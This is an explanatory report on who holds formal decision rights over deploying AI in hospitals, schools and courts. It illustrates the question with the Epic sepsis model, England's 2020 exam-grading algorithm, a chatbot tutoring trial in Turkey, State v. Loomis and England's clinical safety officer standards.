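# Professional approval of AI in healthcare, education and justice

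## What does it mean for a professional to hold a decision right over an AI system?

Medicine, teaching and law are professions whose members train for years, answer to rules of conduct, and usually need a licence or a formal appointment to practise. The hospitals, schools and courts where they work now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read X-rays, mark essays and estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Managers, purchasing officers and government departments often choose this software, and the clinicians, teachers, judges and lawyers who have to work with it may first hear of it when it appears on their screens. Many of them want a formal say before that happens.

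A decision right is a recognised power to settle a question, or to take a defined part in settling it. An advisory role is weaker, because the people in charge hear the advice but need not follow it. With AI, the question is usually whether to deploy a system, which means putting it into real use in an institution or offering it to the public. The people who want this right are domain experts, who trained in the field and practise in it, such as nurses, head teachers and defence lawyers.

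### Who can say yes or no

Suppose a company builds a program that flags chest X-rays that look like pneumonia, and a mid-sized hospital is thinking of buying it. Several parties can stop the program before it affects a patient.

The developer chooses the training data, the error rate it will tolerate and the day it starts selling the system. Doctors on its staff or among its paid advisers can object, but the developer decides. The hospital's own doctors take part only if the developer invites them.

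The regulator comes next, if there is one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires many medical AI systems to meet standards of safety and efficacy before sale, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, an article in The Regulatory Review about the law professor Nicholson Price's work. Diagnostic AI in radiology falls under the rules for medical devices, but the risk scores that emergency departments use are often home-made and unregulated (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). Price (2026), in *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, describes FDA guidance that tells developers when the agency will not count a system as a device. So the pneumonia program would probably need clearance, but a score that the hospital's own analysts wrote might not.

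Then the hospital decides whether to buy. At UCI Health in California, according to *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review, vendors fill in a long questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias. IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers vet the answers, and proposals that pass go to an AI governance committee led by a doctor. Hospitals still need to do their own review after a regulator approves a system. Price cites a study of a pneumonia algorithm that did well at the hospital where its makers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to pick up features of the original hospital's surroundings. Only local validation, a test on the institution's own patients and in its own routines, would catch that. Price notes that many smaller hospitals lack the expertise and staff for this.

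Inside the hospital, the head of radiology may decide, without going to the committee, whether the program runs on every scan or only at night, how suspicious an image must look before the program flags it, and who sees the flag.

The individual doctor decides last, and can use the program or ignore it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 16 practitioners and researchers from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, distinguishes an organisation's choice to procure a tool from a professional's voluntary choice to consult it. It separates both from reliance, the rate at which people replace their own first judgment with the machine's. Not every professional can choose whether to consult a tool. One legal interviewee described defence attorneys who could once cross-examine an expert about a client's risk of reoffending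 and who now receive a score whether they want one or not.

### From being told to being able to stop it

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked the ways city governments involve citizens on a ladder, from empty gestures up to citizen control. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adapts the ladder to AI and keeps Arnstein's main idea that participation depends on how much power people get, regardless of how many attend the meeting. Asking people for feedback without giving them any power counts as tokenism. A similar ranking works for professionals, and the imaginary hospital can illustrate each step.

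| Right | What the holder can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being informed | Learn of the deployment | The hospital emails its radiologists that the program starts on Monday. |
| Being consulted | Give a view before the decision | Managers hold a meeting, collect comments and then decide. |
| Advising, with a duty on others to reply | Give advice that the decision-maker must answer | The radiologists ask for a three-month trial, and the chief executive must explain in writing why she refuses. |
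| Voting | Cast one of several votes | A radiologist has one of nine votes on the AI committee. |
| Sign-off | Approve by name, as a condition of use | The program cannot start until the head of radiology signs the form. |
| Veto | Stop a deployment that others with authority want | The medical staff committee refuses, and the hospital's board cannot go ahead. |
| Sole authority | Decide alone | A doctor who owns her practice buys the program, or doesn't, and asks nobody. |
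| Suspension | Halt a system already in use | The patient safety officer switches the program off after three missed cases. |

Much of the law falls at the weak end of the table. The European Union's AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk AI system at the workplace (European Commission, *Article 26*). "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses in fields such as employment and education. The article itself does not require employers to wait for an answer. This duty has not yet taken effect. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

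A duty to reply makes advice more awkward to ignore, but it can still be ignored. Many bodies with impressive names, including Utah's medical board, only advise. A committee seat may also give its holder less power than it appears to. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises, distinguishes attendance (being in the room), voice (speaking there) and voting (having the institutional authority to determine the outcome). Some committees' rules separate voting from non-voting members, as Brazil's do for AI in the courts.

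Sign-off and veto both let a professional block a deployment, but they differ when the professional does nothing. If the head of radiology never signs the form, the program stays off, whereas the holder of a plain veto has to notice the proposal and object in time to stop it. Sign-off and veto also differ in how well they withstand pressure, since a hospital can replace a head of department who refuses to sign.

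Under American research law, an institutional review board, a kind of ethics board, examines the plan before researchers test a drug on people, and can block the study by withholding approval. Under the eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, the institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. HHS's *Inadequate IRB Records* points to the parallel rules for research that the US health department oversees, under which a board can also suspend or end its approval when researchers break its requirements or when subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

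The rows are only roughly in order. One vote in nine can carry less weight than advice that the chief executive has to answer in public, and a body may be able to suspend a system it had no part in approving. Power on paper can also differ from power in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A committee that has only the vendor's own figures and approves whatever the data team recommends has formal authority without real authority, while an adviser whom the chief executive always follows has real authority without the formal right to decide.

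### Approving a system and checking its outputs

Approving the pneumonia program means deciding whether the hospital uses it at all, whereas in case-level review a doctor looks at each output before anyone acts on it. Case-level review is usually called having a "human in the loop". In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price gives the example of software that examines a photograph of a skin lesion. There is a human in the loop if a dermatologist confirms the software's finding that the lesion is precancerous, but not if the software delivers that finding itself.

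The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for specialists in health data, distinguishes a "governance loop" from a "clinical loop" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. The governance loop covers what an institution deploys, who approves it, what evidence they need and which trade-offs they accept. The clinical loop covers whether a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides the tool's output. AMIA adds a loop for design and one for monitoring and updates, and it wants people with the relevant expertise to have power in all four.

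Rules and promises about human oversight often concern the clinical loop alone. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the AI Act on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. But the deploying organisation assigns these people to oversee a system that it has already decided to use. The organisation also has the duty to suspend a system that may present a risk. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the hospital chain CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools and promises that a clinician will always stand between any tool and any patient where autonomous diagnosis or action is concerned. The promise does not cover who chose those tools.

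A radiologist who overrides a false alarm corrects one case, but she cannot change the threshold that produced the alarm, and she does not see the alarms that reached her colleagues. Overriding can also put the clinician at risk. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may go through needless treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify the decision, and she is liable for the delay if the algorithm turns out to be right. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, argue that human review protects people only if the reviewer has knowledge of the system, time, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

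The two jobs also affect each other, and not always helpfully. AMIA observes that people generally regard tools that work through a clinician as lower risk than tools that act by themselves, and FDA guidance stresses that clinicians should be able to review the basis of each recommendation. The expectation that a doctor will check a system's output can therefore reduce the scrutiny the system gets before it reaches her. Price instead wants regulators to test medical AI as an independent tool with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples afterwards. But the best reason for keeping some case-level review is that the provider in the room presumably knows the patient, as Price (2025) says of the present arrangement in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, while an approval committee does not.

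### Expert or delegate

Suppose the hospital's AI committee reserves one seat for a radiologist. The chief medical officer could appoint someone because she knows imaging and has studied AI, or the hospital's thirty radiologists could elect the same person. She would have one vote either way.

Suppose a committee is voting on a pneumonia program. One member has tested it and found it accurate, but the colleagues who can replace her on the committee expect it to cut the night rota, and they oppose it by 24 to 6. She should vote yes if she holds the seat for her knowledge, but if she is there as their delegate, she should either vote no or explain her yes vote to them.

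Political philosophers have long had a version of this dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, delegates follow the expressed preferences of the people who sent them, and trustees follow their own judgment about what is best. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he gives up his judgment for their opinion. The appointed expert resembles Burke's trustee only in part, because she is appointed by the chief medical officer, who can also remove her, rather than elected by voters. Any control over her therefore lies with management.

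An expert is useful to the committee only if she has nothing to gain from the result, whereas a delegate is there to defend the radiologists' interests. Institutions sometimes blur these roles to their own advantage. In 2004 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that some federal agencies had long appointed most or all members of their advisory committees as "representatives" of outside groups. Representatives did not have to pass a conflict-of-interest review, yet the agencies asked them for advice on behalf of the government, as if they were independent experts.

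The EU set up separate bodies for its AI Act, both with only an advisory role. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announces a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum with members from academia, civil society and industry.

A person can also become a representative because other people treat them as one. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, calls this audience conferral, and it can happen to someone who does not know about it or want it. A hospital that appoints one friendly radiologist and then announces that "our radiologists" support the program has treated her as a representative of the other twenty-nine.

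### What makes the right formal

A formal right has a legal basis, a defined scope and a consequence for anyone who ignores it. French works councils, which are elected to represent a company's staff, illustrate this, although they speak for employees and not for a profession. The lawyers' alliance L&E Global reports in *The Works Council Must be Consulted on the Use of AI* (2025) that a trade press company introduced AI tools to help draft articles and refused to consult its council. In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended the tools until the company held a proper consultation, but it did not give the council the power to refuse them.

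Courts still disagree about the scope of this right. In February 2026 a Paris court held that introducing Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 did not require consultation, because the project was not important enough. The law firm CMS notes in *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* that a series of earlier rulings had reached the opposite conclusion, including one from Nanterre less than two weeks before.

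CommonSpirit's promise, by contrast, appears to rest on the institution's own policy. Such a commitment may work well from day to day, but the managers who made it can change it.

Four questions bring out most of what matters in any scheme that claims to give professionals a say.

1. **Who chooses the experts?** The answer shows whether they are independent, whom they answer to, and often whether they know enough. The US health department found that members present at one review board's meetings lacked the background to judge the research in front of them. They held a veto all the same.
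2. **What may they decide?** They may have a say over the system or only over single outputs, and over every system or only the "important" ones.
3. **When?** Before the hospital signs a contract, a refusal is cheap. Afterwards it means writing off money and retraining staff. Some systems also go on learning in use, as AMIA warns, so last year's approval may cover a program that no longer behaves in the same way.
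4. **Who can overrule them?** It may be a chief executive, a minister, a court or nobody, and it matters whether that person has to give reasons.

The decision rights of American review boards are mostly clear. A board can approve, refuse or suspend a study, both before it starts and while it runs, and no official of the institution can approve a study that the board has not approved. A hospital that says only "a clinician reviews every result" has described the clinician's role while an AI system is in use, but not whether clinicians can decide on the system before it is introduced, whether they can refuse or suspend it, or whether anyone can overrule them.

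## What would clinicians, teachers and lawyers check that a general review would miss?

UCI Health's questionnaire for vendors covers privacy, transparency and bias. These are good questions, but a bank could put them to its payroll software supplier, and they don't address the particular purpose of a hospital, school or court. Professionals who want a say over AI usually argue that they would notice when a tool fails that purpose, because their rules of practice train them to look. It is harder to establish whether a statistician or privacy officer would have noticed the same failures, and the evidence from four well-documented cases is mixed.

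### What clinicians defend

Clinicians care about an AI tool's accuracy for their own patients because a cancer centre and a county hospital treat different patients, order tests at different times and record them differently. A vendor can report average accuracy across its test sites, but clinicians are responsible for the patients at their own hospital.

The standard of care is the treatment that a competent practitioner would give in the same circumstances, and courts use it to decide whether a doctor has been negligent. An accurate AI tool can still push staff away from it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in Henderson, Nevada, where a hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman in the emergency department for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse who was helping there, to start the intravenous fluids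 that the protocol called for. But Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys already could not keep up, and the extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The flag may have been correct. A reviewer who counted true and false alarms would have missed the problem, because the danger lay in the treatment that the hospital had attached to the alarm.

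A warning helps a patient only if it reaches someone who can act on it, so clinicians also ask who receives an alert, how fast they must respond and what they should do. Nurses at UC Davis Health in California asked managers such questions about BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracked the heart rate, temperature and breathing of patients on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers but said the device could help detect bleeding strokes early. She objected that those vital signs change late in a stroke, and that BioButton measured none of the early signs, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient. The hospital stopped using the device after a pilot of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

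Consent and confidentiality protect patients' control over their bodies and personal information. A doctor may not treat a competent adult who refuses, since the patient bears the risk. Patients would also tell doctors less about drinking, sex and violence at home if they didn't expect it to stay private. Hospitals have quickly adopted AI tools that record consultations and write up the notes. A privacy officer can check where the vendor stores the recordings and who can open them, but the doctor is better placed to notice if a patient stops talking once the recording starts.

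### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to calculate a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals started using it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

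Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used the records of 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019 to determine which involved sepsis, then compared the results with the model's scores. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), but it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total. Staff would have had to examine roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

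Clinicians would learn more by comparing the model with what staff were already doing. Staff gave many of the patients with sepsis timely antibiotics without the model's help. The model flagged 183 patients whom staff had not treated in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In an interview for University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor and one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap between the two AUC figures to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model built this way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already spotted, at about the time they spot it. When Singh's team removed the scores that came after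 a clinician had intervened, most of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared. Jenna Wiens, a Michigan computer scientist, later suspected a related fault in the model's inputs. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), she thought some of the data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, since patients get blood cultures and antibiotics only after they begin to look septic.

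Epic disputed the conclusions. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports its two main replies. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients, and it said Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. The second reply is weak because the AUC does not depend on any threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Later work also supported Michigan's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and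 more patients with several illnesses at once.

A statistician with Michigan's records could easily have calculated the model's AUC, but one who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis might well have reproduced something close to Epic's figure and approved the model. Seeing that the definition was wrong for the purpose required knowing how doctors bill and when they order antibiotics. A privacy review would not have addressed the problem.

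Nurses had already complained about a different problem. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The researchers then counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. In the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts per day rose by 43%, which raised the share of patients with an alert from 9% to 21%. Some of the rise was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Neither the nurses nor the study measured the model's accuracy, but the nurses could no longer respond to the alerts, and that was reason enough to pause them. Singh, who also led the hospital's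 committee on clinical AI, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the nurses' reports prompted his team to look at the scores from that period.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which a hospital can retune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia a threshold of 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could set its own far too high or too low. Even at each site's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

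The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. An emergency nurse who knows how long the laboratory takes at night could predict the problem before the hospital bought it. The researchers did not set out to measure whether the new version saves lives.

Local validation is now consistent with Epic's own guidance to customers, according to a company spokesperson quoted by the journalist Vaidya. Yet in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

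### What teachers defend

Examiners call a test valid when its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A timed history essay typed on a school laptop, for instance, may partly measure typing. Universities and employers use grades to choose between people they have never met, so an invalid grade misleads them and is unfair to the pupil.

Teachers would check whether a tool helps pupils learn, which is separate from whether it improves their finished work. They set essays and algebra problems because pupils learn by doing them, and nobody needs the essay afterwards. Office work is usually done to produce the finished document, so a reviewer who mostly handles office software will naturally ask whether a tool helps people produce better work faster. In a classroom, a tool can pass that test by doing the pupils' thinking for them.

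Teachers would also check whether a tool suits a child's age. A seven-year-old is still learning to concentrate, get on with others and keep trying when something is hard, and a tool that suits a university student may interfere with that. The harm would be slow and would not show in any single answer. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* warns of fewer chances for independent thinking and greater dependence on automated tools, and calls for a moratorium on generative AI products for pupils until the end of secondary school. The union represents 117,000 educators, and its toolkit is campaign material that defends jobs as well as children.

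Academic freedom is the freedom of teachers and researchers, above all in universities, to teach and publish what they judge to be true without punishment from a government, a donor or an employer. Without it, the people best able to find errors in the official view could be punished for pointing them out. A marking tool could unintentionally erode this freedom if it gave low marks to every interpretation its makers had not thought of. School teachers have a narrower version, usually called professional autonomy, which covers how they teach more than what they teach.

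### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. In England these were chiefly GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and on which university places depend. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades and chose a fairly traditional statistical model. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) applies the lessons from this case to AI and any other data-driven method for supporting public decisions.

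As Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains, teachers first sent in the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The grades looked too generous to Ofqual. Accepting them would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and the share with a B or better from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day.

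Ofqual therefore chose a model that first predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. It based the prediction on the school's results in recent years, adjusted if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The model then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them, highest first. For most classes, it did not use the grades that teachers had submitted. In groups of fewer than 15, Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight because no statistical model could predict results for so few pupils reliably. Teachers' grades tended to be optimistic, so this favoured small classes over large ones.

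Suppose a school has 50 pupils taking A-level mathematics, and one pupil in 25 has received an A* in past years. If this year's group has a similar record in earlier exams, the model allots two A* grades. The pupil whom the teachers rank third gets an A at best, however good her work is, because her grade depends partly on the results of earlier pupils. The same problem affected grades throughout schools that had recently improved. Schools Week (2020) described one, Kingsley, where 31% of pupils had reached grade 4 in English language the year before and staff now expected 70%.

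Ofqual saw part of the danger when it rejected the idea of predicting each pupil's result from her own earlier exams. The correlation between earlier results and A-level results is only 0.57 to 0.71, which is informative about a group, but Ofqual thought it wrong to let it determine an individual's grade. It then tested the chosen model on 2019 data, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects more than 90% of predictions fell within one grade of the real result. Ofqual found this error broadly similar to the ordinary inconsistency of human marking. However, it tested the model on the assumption that the schools' rankings were correct. And a prediction one grade too low could keep a pupil who needs an A from studying medicine.

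When the A-level results came out in August, about 40% of them were lower than the teachers' grades. BBC's *Schools minister Nick Gibb was warned about exam algorithm in July* reports that the government withdrew the model within days and used the teachers' grades for both A levels and GCSEs. The model had marked poorer pupils down further from their teachers' grades than better-off pupils. Ofqual had found no evidence of bias, and the Office for Statistics Regulation accepted that the gaps between groups had not widened. These findings are compatible because Ofqual was comparing the results with those of earlier years, in which poorer pupils had already done worse.

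Several people had warned in time. The best placed was Sir Jon Coles, a former senior education official who ran United Learning, a group of 87 schools. The Independent's *Gavin Williamson and Ofqual warned of flaws in A-level results system* cites his estimate that the grades would be only 75% accurate. Coles told the public pandemic inquiry that he had raised his concerns repeatedly between March and July. Schools Week's *‘It’s too late to do anything’* reports his account that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, conceded in July that he might be right but said it was too late to act. An adviser's email from the time records a softer conclusion, that no obvious route avoided all the problems. Nick Gibb, the schools minister, confirmed that he had heard the warning, called a meeting with Ofqual and come away reassured. Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) reports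 that the House of Commons education committee also published a warning about bias in July. FE Week's *Ofqual’s independence questioned as regulator buried its head in the sand* reports that the committee's chair later accused Ofqual of having "buried its head in the sand". Coles held an advisory role at most, and he said that advice from school leaders seemed to vanish into a black hole.

Statisticians, like teachers, know that a model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about unusual cases. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that Ofqual and its counterparts in the rest of the UK had secured only limited agreement among professional statisticians. It also judged that complaints about grades far below teachers' predictions were foreseeable, and that regulators should have examined such cases before results day. Regulators had mostly checked totals and left individuals to the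 appeals process. Teachers could have identified the pupils concerned. That would have helped because, according to a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) published, no statistical method can distinguish a school that has really improved from one that has marked too kindly. Somebody has to look at the pupils' work to tell the difference. Teachers are not neutral judges of that work, as their predictions of how pupils would do on a good day had shown, but in January 2021 the government still promised to trust them instead of algorithms for that summer's grades.

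### The tutoring trial in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, tested whether a chatbot helps pupils learn mathematics. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam on the same material without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version, which the researchers had instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied it with the solution to each problem, common mistakes and advice on how to respond.

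During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so the teachers' safeguards removed most of the harm but did not improve exam scores. The most likely explanation is that many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for the answer and copied it. They did not realise that they had learned less.

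A reviewer who had seen only the practice results would have recommended both chatbots. So would a careful statistician who had not been told that the closed-book exam was the outcome that counted. Once told, she could run the comparison better than a teacher could, because a teacher with one class cannot see what the pupils would have learned without the chatbot. Teachers in the trial helped to build the safer version, which is a different contribution from warning against the unsafe one. GPT-4, now an old model, made many mistakes on these problems. A newer model would give pupils more correct answers to copy, which makes the lesson about finished work more relevant today, though a school would have to run the trial again to learn how large the effect is.

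### What judges and lawyers defend

A court must give reasons that the losing party can contest, so that a defendant can check whether the judge has made a mistake and a higher court can correct it. Without reasons, neither can check the answer, even if it is accurate.

In an individual hearing, the judge listens to the person and then decides on the facts of their case. People with the same age, postcode and record behave differently, and the law punishes them for what they have done rather than for what similar people tend to do. Even sound statistics about groups can conflict with this principle.

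Equality of the parties requires that each side can see and test the material the other relies on. A prosecutor can draw on the police and the state's laboratories, while a defendant may have one overworked public defender, so rules on disclosure and cross-examination exist to reduce this imbalance. Judicial independence protects everyone from a court that takes instructions. Software can undermine that protection because a supplier or a ministry can influence thousands of decisions by changing one threshold, without ever speaking to a judge. The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), which governs AI in Brazil's courts, includes due process, adversarial proceedings and the possibility of contesting a system's results among its principles.

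### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The usual background report, which state officials prepared before sentencing, included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. He scored as high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

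Loomis appealed. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not find out how the tool had weighed his answers. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that the tool took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, that he and the judge had seen the same report, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies have raised questions about how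 the tool classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The absence of local validation is the same failing as in the sepsis case, and any competent statistician would have asked about it. Statisticians can test even a secret formula, because they need only the scores and the outcomes. The news organisation ProPublica did this in 2016 with more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot equalise that likelihood, the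 false positive rate and the false negative rate at once. Someone therefore has to choose which of these to equalise, on legal and moral grounds.

Loomis's first complaint was that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the formula was secret. No statistical test or improvement in accuracy would have resolved this. A privacy officer or procurement manager might have regarded the secrecy as ordinary commercial confidentiality, but a defence lawyer sees evidence that cannot be questioned. Nearly a decade after the ruling, the legal interviewee in Yu and Talwalkar's study had the same complaint about risk scores.

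The background report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be, but the sentencing judge, who had full authority over the case, referred to the score anyway. At a later hearing, an expert for the defence testified that judges had no way of knowing how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even which state those people came from. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the Supreme Court still had a limited understanding of the tool after questioning both sides' lawyers about it, and that this was a serious problem. Some legal systems have since gone further than warnings. Brazil, for example, bars its courts from using predictions of reoffending to justify their decisions.

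### Who is placed to notice

The table gives a typical failure for each requirement and the people most likely to see it first. Spotting several of these failures takes a professional and a statistician working together, and even people well placed to notice a failure may miss it.

| Field | Requirement | Typical failure | Who is placed to notice it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | Accuracy on the local population | The score sorts patients well at the vendor's test sites and poorly at this hospital. | A statistician with the hospital's records, and clinicians who know when the illness really begins |
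| Healthcare | Fit with the standard of care | A correct alert triggers a treatment that would harm this patient. | The nurse or doctor at the bedside |
| Healthcare | Escalation to a clinician | Alerts come too often, too late or with no clear instruction. | The nurses who receive them |
| Healthcare | Consent and confidentiality | A vendor keeps recordings it should delete, or patients begin to hold things back. | A privacy officer for the recordings, a clinician for the silence |
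| Education | A test that measures what it claims | A pupil's grade depends on how earlier pupils at the school did. | Statisticians for the pattern, teachers for the individual pupil |
| Education | Learning as opposed to finished work | Marks rise in practice and fall in an exam without the tool. | Teachers who test pupils unaided, and researchers who can compare classes |
| Education | Children's development | Young pupils stop attempting hard tasks on their own. | Teachers and parents, over months |
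| Education | Academic freedom | A marking tool penalises interpretations that its makers did not expect. | Lecturers in the subject |
| Justice | Reasons a party can contest | The supplier keeps the formula secret. | Defence lawyers |
| Justice | An individual hearing | A group statistic takes the place of facts about the person. | Defence lawyers and judges |
| Justice | Equality of the parties | The prosecution relies on a tool that the defence cannot test. | Defence lawyers, above all public defenders |
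| Justice | Judicial independence | A supplier changes a threshold, and judges follow the new scores out of habit. | Judges for the change, outside researchers for the habit |

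## Which approval powers do clinicians hold today?

A nurse who sees that an alarm leads to the wrong treatment can refuse to give that treatment to one patient, but she can stop the alarm for everyone only if a law, a contract or her employer gives her that power. England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closest to giving clinicians a formal sign-off over new software, and researchers have measured how often its hospitals follow the rules. Elsewhere, clinicians more often sit on a hospital committee, advise a regulator, or make the final decision about individual patients.

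### England's clinical safety officers

Since 2009 England has had two standards for managing the risks that software poses to patients. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make the software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and other care organisations that use it. Both cover health software in general, including electronic patient records and AI systems, and both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. New software therefore has to satisfy two officers, one working for its maker and one for the organisation using it.

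Suppose an English hospital wants to buy the pneumonia program. The hospital's officer might bring radiologists, nurses and IT staff together for a workshop and ask what could go wrong. The program might stop running one night, and a junior doctor might mistake an unflagged scan for a clear one. The team enters this hazard in a hazard log, along with its possible effect on patients, the controls that would reduce the risk (such as an on-screen banner whenever the program is down), and the risk that remains. The officer then reviews or writes the clinical safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe to release.

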